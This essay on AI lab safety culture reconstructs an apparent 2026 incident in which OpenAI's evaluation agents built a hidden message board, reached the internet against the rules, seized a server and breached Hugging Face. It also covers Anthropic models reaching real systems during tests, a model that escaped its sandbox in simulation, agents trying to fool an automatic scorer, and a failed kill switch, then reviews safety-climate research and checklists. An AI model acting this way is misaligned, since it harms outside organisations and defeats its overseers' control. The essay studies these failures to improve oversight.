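No outsider appears to have interviewed the staff who handled OpenAI's alert of 27 June in this way. But on 26 August OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, the technical report that describes the alert and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give enough dates to trace roughly what people knew and decided. Anthropic published an account of its own failures five days later.

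### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI intended its agents to work alone, and many of them to work without internet access. In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the server that supplied their software packages, and by 26 May some were also using it to get online. The agents later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They thought it might hold material about their tests.

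The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity went on into June | How far it would spread |
| 27 June | Responders traced a port sweep to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Agents had made themselves administrators of the server the day before |
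| 5–6 July | Responders looking into an outage found that agents had taken control of the server | They took it offline, closed the known weaknesses, rebuilt it and told its maker | The leaders of the response were unaware of the message board |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was working | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations | Agents would be back online the next day |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | The intruders were OpenAI's agents |
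| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the evaluation, and the next day linked it to Hugging Face | Until then, that the two events were connected |

The sighting in late May may have been the most harmful one to ignore, because the model that later did most of the damage was in training around that time. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during a training run that contributed to this model. By leaving the message board in place, OpenAI may have given the model several weeks of practice in using one.

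Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run, but this merges two events a month apart. On 27 June, on-call staff advised letting the evaluation run. OpenAI has not explained how the team that saw the activity in May responded, or whether the on-call staff in June had heard from that team.

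The responders on 27 June had found the message board and knew that agents were using the server to reach other parts of the network. In ordinary network security, tracing suspicious traffic to one of your own tests is good news because it rules out an intruder. Responders used to that reasoning might well have thought the case was closed, even though the intrusion here came from the test itself.

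By contrast, staff responded quickly on 5 July. They took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials, and reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July. But OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" in charge of the response. This could mean that nobody told them about the board, or that somebody did and they missed its significance. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the board.

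Gaps in the leaders' knowledge affected the decision to restart. Closing the known weaknesses is a sensible response to an intruder who has found them, but a poor one to a large group of agents that look for new weaknesses and share what they find. NASA's engineers had made a similar mistake when they raised the pressure of the O-ring leak test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that after the restart, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, evidently without knowing what they would join. Many runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack wound down. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the decisive alert until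 a week later.

A person with the authority to stop an experiment also needs a reliable way to stop it. Staff began shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July they had reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Tom's Hardware reported that David Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI mentions a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

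### Warnings in the test itself

OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Someone would also have had to act on the page, and the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, had not prevented it.

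The evaluation's results contained another warning. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the people who built the evaluation had said that some tasks might be impossible. Agents with no honest way to succeed had looked for other ways. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198, making an unsolved task nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

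Researchers could have noticed those 198 tasks without predicting a break-in. But a task that no model can solve is also useful in a test of maximum ability, because it leaves room to measure the next model, so a researcher could have seen the same numbers and thought the test was good.

### Did OpenAI's staff get used to it?

Normalisation of deviance requires a known standard, repeated departures from it and people who accept those departures. OpenAI's staff had a standard, since the company calls the internet access "disallowed". The agents crossed that boundary many times, but normalisation depends on what people tolerated, and OpenAI describes only two occasions before July when people saw the activity. Different people may have been involved each time.

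The third condition is the most doubtful. Advising that a run could continue was a kind of acceptance, but a week later other staff took the server offline within hours of learning that agents controlled it, which suggests they still cared about the boundary. The events look more like what Barry Turner called an incubation period, in which warning signs build up but are missed or misunderstood.

According to METR's report, however, several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this in May and thought of it as a quirk of the models, normalisation would be a fair description. But METR talked to them after the incident, and they may have learned about it from the investigation.

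### Two employees who wrote to executives

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the break-in. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

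This warning got past most of the points where concerns are usually lost, because the employees recognised a problem, put it in writing and got it to people who could act. It was also specific, and OpenAI later admitted much the same fault: its monitors did not cover the evaluations in which the break-in began. If the report is accurate, executives heard the concern and gave priority to the launch date, a clear case of production pressure.

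The launch date can't explain everything, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack. It was, however, testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a model meant for customers, at the same time. The executives may also have had reasons that don't appear in the emails. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises "a need to move faster".

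Outside researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of bugs, including one that exposed employees' internal communications. Pusateri said the company had acted on such reports immediately. A dated email could settle the disagreement without anyone having to judge motives.

Later in the autumn, The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cited five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They also said that some staff came to think management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

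Those complaints were mostly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they are weak evidence of how anyone handled a message board full of agents. People who remember giving a warning are also easier to find after something has gone wrong. But the complaints make the executives' reported reply look less like an isolated lapse.

### Anthropic's flagged environments

At Anthropic, the warnings came mostly from tools the company had built to detect problems. It started building them after an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, learned to exploit loopholes in its training and nobody noticed until late in the process. The tools then influenced some costly decisions. In February 2026, staff saw a model in training, Mythos Preview, addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the habit appeared.

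By spring, loopholes and misconfigurations in new training environments were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Staff also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. These problems led to the April freeze. Owners had to test and repair their environments, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training.

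The flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed are harder to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the tools flag 90 of those along with 180 sound ones. Two out of three flags are then false alarms. A reviewer who comes to expect false alarms will usually be right, but will let faulty environments through if they dismiss flags without checking them properly. Pressure to clear a queue makes that more likely, even if nobody tells reviewers to work faster.

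Anthropic's own research suggests that wrongly dismissing a warning could have serious consequences. Its researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked systems outside it. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. But this training run concentrated 80 bad environments, and a handful scattered through a much larger mix might have far less effect.

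This case comes closest of all those here to normalisation of deviance. Reviewers knew that flawed environments should not stay in training, but more than once they let some stay. It is unclear whether they had come to think that a flag didn't matter much, or had examined each environment honestly and misjudged it. Their managers had clearly not accepted the situation, since they ordered the freeze.

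### Tests that somebody else ran

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic had supplied the models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, for evaluations in another organisation's test environment. The environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet, but the models had been told that it had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

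Anthropic had relied largely on one defence, the correct configuration of that environment. It monitored some risky evaluations as they happened, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It found the three incidents after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to look.

These gaps remained despite a company-wide push to harden Anthropic's defences, which its security team had begun in early April and which took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic later wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations". OpenAI had similarly monitored its coding agents but not its hacking evaluations. People at both companies seem to have thought of a test more as a way to find out about danger than as something dangerous in itself, much as the staff at Chernobyl had.

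Responsibility was also split between the outside organisation, which controlled the network, and Anthropic, which knew what the model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic called the incidents "a failure of operational security" but also wrote that its internal security had not contributed to them, since they happened in somebody else's environment. Both statements can be true, and together they show how easily each side could have assumed that the other was checking. Widder and Nafus found this kind of assumption among engineers who build AI systems from other people's parts.

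As far as the evidence shows, nobody had come to accept departures from a safety standard. Apparently no standard required several layers of defence in an outside test, and people cannot get used to an open connection they do not know about. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate and different kind of incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for its own test, and the model took actions online that nobody had authorised.

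Anthropic's August Risk Report describes another lapse, an eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers, the programs meant to stop its models from helping with dangerous biology. Classifiers raise no alerts about anything they don't cover, so the gap would have looked much like a period with no dangerous requests. If nobody noticed the gap, it was an oversight and fails the third test. It would count as normalisation only if some staff knew about it and grew used to it.

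### Whether any rule covered the hazard

OpenAI has explained its missed signals differently, saying that they did not fit its existing categories. Its security staff had procedures for intruders, and its safety staff had procedures for models that might be dangerous to release. Agents that teamed up inside the research network did not clearly fall under either set of procedures. If no rule told the people on call what to do, they can't have drifted away from one. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

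This explanation fits the events of 27 June quite well, since the rules on stopping a run were evidently vague. It also fits the fact that leaders in July hadn't grasped the activity the team saw in May, since people seldom forward a report when they can't tell who is responsible for the problem.

But OpenAI did have a rule that agents without permission should not reach the internet, and staff recognised forbidden access when they saw it. It had no rule about who had to act, so the decision depended on what people assumed. The novelty of the hazard therefore makes the staff less blameworthy, but it does not make the group's informal norms less important.

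OpenAI's technical report and post, published on the same day, differ slightly on this point. In the report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the post, it wrote that they "should have", conceding that it fell short of a reasonable standard.

Novelty explains less of what went wrong at Anthropic. Its staff had known for more than a year that models exploit loopholes in training, and had built a review process for this problem. Leaving an internet connection open by mistake is a long-known fault in computing. A missing rule also doesn't explain a gap in a safeguard the company already had.

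Hindsight affects all of these judgements. The staff on call at OpenAI presumably handled many other alerts that spring, and their advice to let those runs continue may have been right nearly every time. How badly one wrong decision reflects on them depends on how many right ones they made.

### Who wrote the record

Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from the two companies. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the break-in, on 21 July, it promised a thorough review with oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee. The resulting report describes the machines in detail but includes almost nothing about the people involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contains essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that shaped its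 response.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out the main independent review. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 in computing credits. It could remove any non-public information from their report. The reviewers stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

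The reviewers' independence made a difference. OpenAI described agents looking for answers online as a main cause of the attack, but METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps, which a company trying to hide something would have been unlikely to do.

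However, the review barely covers the human decisions. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the earlier incidents in training were all out of scope. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. Air crash investigators don't need the airline's permission to read its records or publish their findings, but METR depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledged that this dependence, and its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, had influenced some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions.

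The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October makes a second such review less certain. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of the three dismissed researchers had helped investigate the break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of passing design details to Greenblatt, one of the reviewers. The company says it remains committed to outside evaluators. Anthropic said in August that it was also planning an independent review with METR.

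## How safety culture is measured and what it predicts

METR's reviewers came to OpenAI after the break-in, when staff already knew which alert had mattered. A company can look for problems earlier by surveying its staff about safety climate. Researchers have studied for more than four decades whether the answers to such surveys predict accidents.

Much of this research goes back to Dov Zohar, who published a 40-question survey in 1980 after trying it at 20 Israeli factories. He defined safety climate as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environment" ("molar" means broad or overall), as quoted by Judge, Mosher and Simpson in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*. Workers at the same factory tended to agree with one another, and factories with higher scores had safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective.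 Workers' views of management's attitude to safety were one of the two most important parts of the score. The inspectors' judgement is an imperfect check, however, because the same posters and meetings may impress both inspectors and workers.

### From answers to a score

Surveys usually ask people how much they agree with statements, often on a scale from 1 to 5. A survey of an AI group might include "My manager would rather miss a deadline than skip a safety check" and "People here get annoyed when someone stops a run over a false alarm". Agreeing with the second statement is a bad sign, so the researcher reverses the answer, turning a 5 into a 1. A person's score is the average of their answers, and the group's score is the average of its members' scores.

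That average can hide a disagreement. Suppose five members of one team answer the first question 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, and five members of another answer 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2. Both teams average 4. Researchers often measure agreement with

r = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the variance of the answers and σ² is the variance expected if people answered at random, which is 2 on a five-point scale. The first team's agreement is 0.75 and the second team's is 0. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, a review of 90 studies, treated 0.70 as an acceptable level for combining individual answers into a group score. The second team doesn't have a shared climate, and it would be worth finding out whether the 2 and the 3 came from the people who take the night shifts.

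Scores should also differ between groups, because a company where everyone answers 4 out of politeness would get a perfect agreement score of 1. In *A group-level model of safety climate*, Zohar (2000) surveyed 53 work groups at one manufacturing company and found both agreement within groups and differences between them. Some of the differences probably come from supervisors. In *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, the priority supervisors gave safety predicted their group's score, and the variation in their approach between situations predicted how much the group's members agreed.

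Christian and colleagues list the subjects that surveys cover, including management's commitment, training and rewards, support from supervisors and colleagues, and work pressure. They found no study of one subject on their list, how well a group communicates about safety with people outside it. The gap is unfortunate for AI companies, since warnings at OpenAI seem not to have got from one team to another.

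### What the scores predict

In Christian's review, groups with better safety climates had fewer accidents, with a correlation of −0.39 across 13 samples and 421 groups. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share about 15 per cent of their variation. If both followed a bell curve, about 63 per cent of the groups with above-average climates would have fewer accidents than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Among individuals, the correlation was only −0.14, which corresponds to about 2 per cent shared variation.

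The difference may exist partly because a shared view is more likely to match how managers behave than one person's view, which may reflect a bad week. Accidents are also rare, so most individuals have none, which leaves little variation for their answers to predict.

The evidence mostly suggests that safety climate and accidents are not correlated merely because people who dislike their managers remember more accidents. The correlation for groups was −0.42 when researchers took accidents from medical or official records, and −0.21 when they relied on people's own reports, though only two samples used such reports. The correlation between climate and safe behaviour, at about 0.5, is more doubtful. Among individuals it is based almost entirely on people's descriptions of their own conduct, and anyone who wants to make a good impression can rate both the climate and their own conduct too favourably.

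*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. That is fair if "robust" means that studies repeatedly find the link, but a survey that leaves 85 per cent of the variation unexplained can't show that a group is safe. Most of the evidence also comes from workplaces such as factories, oil platforms and hospitals. Only one of Christian's 90 studies surveyed university laboratories, and it measured the voluntary safety behaviour people reported, not their accidents.

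### Accidents change the scores too

Many studies survey a workforce and compare the answers with past accidents, which makes it hard to tell whether a poor climate led to the accidents or the accidents lowered people's opinion of the company. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two by checking which came first. Group climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries correlated at −0.29 with the group's later climate.

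Both effects seem to matter, but the two figures are too close, and come from too few studies, to show which is stronger. The forward-looking correlation accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries. It also differed a lot between workplaces, so in some a good score may not predict fewer injuries. Predictions got weaker when injuries were counted over longer periods. An annual survey may therefore be out of date for much of the year, particularly at a company that rewrites its procedures every few months.

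Knowing whether poor scores or injuries came first doesn't establish that one caused the other, because dangerous work can produce both. Some surveys add to this problem by asking how risky the job is. Beus and colleagues considered such questions a contamination, since firefighting is dangerous however well the fire service is run, and found that they exaggerated the link between scores and past injuries. In an AI company, people who test hacking agents would presumably report more danger than people who write documentation, even if their managers were equally careful. Questions about management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries best, with a correlation of −0.30 that was fairly consistent across workplaces.

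Injury counts may also be too low. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. If people hide more injuries where the safety climate is bad, official records will understate how much climate matters. Counts of drug errors in the hospital wards Edmondson studied had the same problem.

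An AI company would do better to run its first survey before an incident. If OpenAI had first surveyed its staff in August 2026, a low score could have meant either that a poor climate contributed to the break-in or that the break-in had shaken people's confidence.

### Scientists who feel safe

In the summer of 2012, about 2,400 scientists answered an international survey commissioned by UCLA's Center for Laboratory Safety, which the university set up after Sheri Sangji's death. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, reprinted from Nature in January 2013, reported that 86 per cent thought their laboratory was a safe place to work, yet just under half had been injured at work.

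Those answers don't necessarily conflict, because most of the injuries were cuts, needle pricks and the like, which can happen in a well-run laboratory. Other answers are more worrying. Only 60 per cent had received training on the specific hazards they worked with. More than a quarter of junior researchers had suffered an injury that they never reported to their supervisor, so a supervisor could mistakenly believe that nobody in the group had been hurt.

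Senior and junior scientists also gave different answers. Among senior scientists, 36 per cent said safety was "paramount" and took precedence over everything else in the laboratory, compared with only 12 per cent of junior scientists. About 40 per cent of juniors said people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26 per cent of seniors. The juniors spent more hours at the bench, so they were probably better placed to know. An AI company that surveys mainly team leaders, or publishes one average for everybody, could miss a difference like this.

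The survey had almost 100 questions and went by e-mail to people registered with Nature's website and to research leaders, who could pass it on. Scientists who care about safety may have been more likely to answer. CLP's *Lab safety practices fall short of perceived safety, survey finds* reports that 95 per cent of respondents considered laboratory safety very or quite important to them personally, which suggests that either the respondents were unusually conscientious or few people would answer the question differently.

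Such answers are hard to check against accidents. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, called the field "still underdeveloped" and said researchers had not gathered the data needed on changes in attitudes and behaviour. There were no comprehensive figures on injuries or near misses in academic laboratories, partly because reporting is voluntary, according to the University of Windsor's *Researchers shine light on lack of ‘safety culture’ in academic labs*. When Trant, a chemist, joined his department's safety committee, he looked for training that had been shown to reduce accidents. He found little, according to University Affairs' *Paper raises concerns about the lack of research on academic lab safety*. Research laboratories resemble AI groups more than steel mills do, but the evidence from steel mills is much better.

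### Grading companies from outside

Outsiders can't usually survey a frontier lab's staff, so they grade what they can see. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published experts' grades for leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that none of the nine companies scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

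The 2026 AI Safety Index grades companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers used public data and information the companies provided, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. This is a reasonable way to judge companies' promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone can check for such changes by comparing two versions of a policy, but a staff survey might miss them.

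The index is a much weaker way to judge working practice. A company could earn a better grade by publishing a better policy on stopping experiments, before anyone on call changed their behaviour. By the end of July, the two highest-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. This doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, because they may build more capable agents, test them harder, and be better at noticing and admitting failures than the companies below them. But anyone who used the index to predict which companies would keep their agents contained would have had little warning of these break-ins.

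### Counting what people do

A group can also measure conduct directly from its own records. After Sangji's death, Susan Silbey led a project at MIT that used seven years of inspection records to track changes in safety culture. AI groups should find this easier, since computers already log most alerts, approvals and checks.

Four measures seem especially useful. Imagine that a research group's figures improve on all of them between spring and summer.

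| Measure | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) time from alert to halt | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Dismissed flags that a later review upheld | 9 of 180 | 2 of 180 |
| Waivers granted | 12 | 4 |
| Checks skipped in the week before a deadline | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The first figure counts only the runs that somebody stopped. Suppose the group had 20 alerts in each season and stopped ten runs in spring but only the four most obvious ones in summer. The typical halt would be faster in summer because the figure would leave out the harder cases. It would leave out OpenAI's alert of 27 June too, since staff advised letting the run continue. The group should also report how many alerts led to a halt and how long the other runs continued. Staff could still improve both numbers by stopping every run immediately, so somebody should check how many halts were unnecessary, without expecting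 that number to be zero.

The second figure depends on how many dismissed flags reviewers recheck. If they found nine errors in 90 rechecked flags in spring and two in 20 in summer, the error rate was 10 per cent both times. A company that wrongly dismisses flags, as Anthropic did, could make the problem seem to disappear by ending the second review. Rechecking a random sample every month, with reviewers who don't know the first decision, would be better. The sample should be fairly large, because two errors in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent.

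The number of waivers can fall because people have started skipping the procedure without asking for one, or because each waiver covers more experiments. Four waivers that cover 15 experiments each are more of a concern than twelve that cover one each. NASA waived its launch constraint on the O-rings flight after flight, and a single permanent waiver would have lowered the count without making the shuttle any safer. The group should count the experiments that went ahead under a waiver as well as the waivers.

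People may have started rushing checks instead of skipping them, and a check that used to take 40 minutes and now takes five still counts as done. Comparing the time spent and the faults found would help, and the group could plant a few known faults to see how many its reviewers catch. It should also compare deadline weeks with quiet ones, because if people skip a fifth of the checks in both, the deadline isn't the reason.

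No frontier lab appears to publish figures like these regularly. OpenAI's account of the break-in gives only single examples, such as how long the first shutdowns took after the alert of 19 July. No one seems to have tested whether such figures predict incidents at AI companies. A large lab could test this by recording each team's figures and survey answers for six months, then comparing them with the team's near misses over the next six, adjusting for how dangerous its experiments were. Someone outside the teams would have to count the near misses.

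## What makes groups keep to their procedures

If a company's figures show that people are skipping checks, it still has to decide what to change. One of the most closely studied remedies is the surgical checklist, which seemed to save many lives in one trial but very few when a government required it.

### Checklists in operating theatres

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item list that surgical teams go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members give their names and roles, confirm who the patient is and where to cut, and discuss what could go wrong. The list can catch a forgotten antibiotic. It also gives a junior nurse a moment when everyone expects her to speak, so she can raise a doubt without interrupting the surgeon.

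The trial took place at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, in 2007 and 2008. It compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

The study had no control group, so it cannot establish that the checklist caused the improvement. The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as counting the sponges. Staff completed all six for 34 per cent of patients before the checklist and for 57 per cent afterwards. Deaths fell by nearly half even though staff still missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten. Either other parts of the checklist, such as having staff introduce themselves, prevented many of the deaths, or something else improved at the same time.

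Ontario then tried surgical checklists on a much larger scale, and from July 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could easily be chance, and complications hardly changed. The results rule out anything close to the halving in the earlier trial, but there may still have been a small benefit. If the drop in deaths was real, it meant about 60 lives saved in three months.

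Part of the difference is probably because Ontario had less room to improve. In the eight-hospital trial, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent at the poorer sites, but only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent at the richer ones, where the change could have been due to chance. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, which found almost 30 per cent lower odds of death after a Chilean hospital adopted the checklist, also suggests that checklists help most where standards are not yet high.

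The eight hospitals also introduced the list differently from those in Ontario. Each had a local leader, support from its administrators, information about its own weaknesses and a visit from the researchers. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require teams to train together. Most large community hospitals there later reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* drew on an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard to question such figures. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, staff completed the whole list in only 39 per cent of operations after the hospital made it mandatory. Death rates fell only among patients whose teams completed the list, though teams may skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die.

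*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that surgical checklists did not consistently reduce complications after surgery. William Berry and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a twelve-part programme in South Carolina that tried to change how surgical teams behaved as well as how they filled in the checklist. Its organisers reported that the death rate fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent at the 14 hospitals that finished the programme and rose slightly elsewhere in the state. But those 14 hospitals had volunteered, so they may have been improving anyway.

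Anthropic now asks organisations that test its models' hacking skills to follow something like a checklist. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope, and should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be wrong. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, which would have drawn attention to the 198 unsolved tasks in OpenAI's evaluation. A tester could tick off these items alone in a minute, but the surgical evidence, though mixed, is a reason to go through them aloud with whoever runs the network, who may know about a connection the tester doesn't.

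### Sailors who can stop a launch

In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers. Serious accidents were rare, although Perrow's theory of normal accidents seems to imply that they should be common. Jets land about a minute apart on a moving deck, close to fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are barely out of school and soon move on. The researchers used the term high-reliability organisations for places that had few serious accidents despite such hazards, and tried to work out what their members did differently.

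A 1987 paper on aircraft carrier flight operations described a strict hierarchy that loosened when the deck got busy, so that decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Several people monitored the same operation and spoke up if something sounded wrong. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flights without asking first if they saw a danger. Officers might review the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong and often praised one publicly for being right. Stop authority worked there because the way officers treated sailors who used it supported the written rule.

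The carrier studies can't show that these habits prevented accidents, because the researchers chose only organisations with good records. Carriers had also had disasters, including a 1967 fire on the USS Forrestal that killed 134 people. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had a similar reputation for reliability, and found a long series of near misses and a reluctance to report them.

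Even if the habits work at sea, research groups may find some of them hard to copy. A carrier's crew practises the same operations thousands of times, and the navy can afford extra people to watch. In peacetime, a captain can also delay a launch without losing business to a competitor. The norm about stopping looks easier to copy. A research manager could publicly thank someone who halted a run over a false alarm. This would take little effort, and colleagues would remember it.

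### Safety staff with their own budget

The Presidential Commission on Challenger found that nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the conference call the night before the launch. It recommended a safety office independent of the shuttle programme, and NASA created one that reported to the head of the agency. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing.

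The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's new safety office could write policy but had little power over the people who did the safety work. Those people were funded by the shuttle programme, whose decisions they were supposed to question. Safety staff attended the meetings during Columbia's flight but were passive.

The board also found much the same drift as before Challenger. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. NASA came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. After Columbia's launch, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers turned them down. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it was safe. Managers were working towards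 a February 2004 deadline for the space station, and NASA had distributed a screensaver that counted down to it.

The board therefore recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Separate funding matters because a safety officer may report to the chief executive and still depend on a project manager for next year's budget, a weakness that an organisation chart may not show. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss, but this is weak evidence that NASA's reforms worked. At the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 flights without a loss was already about two in three.

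Independence can also reduce cooperation if it separates safety staff from researchers. In Huising's comparison of compliance staff at universities, researchers cooperated less with the group they rarely saw. A lab could pay its safety staff from a separate budget but have them work beside the researchers every day. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, so the Columbia board would probably have asked who controls the group's resources and how often the leaders overrule it.

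### Reports of what nearly happened

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA, which had no power over pilots' licences, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Its staff remove names before sharing anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The programme, known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, now receives about 100,000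 reports a year.

A rise in reports may mean either more danger or more trust, as with the drug errors on Edmondson's wards. Collecting warnings also achieves nothing unless someone acts on them. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close together near the airport. The records came from several systems, and the authorities could have analysed them before the collision.

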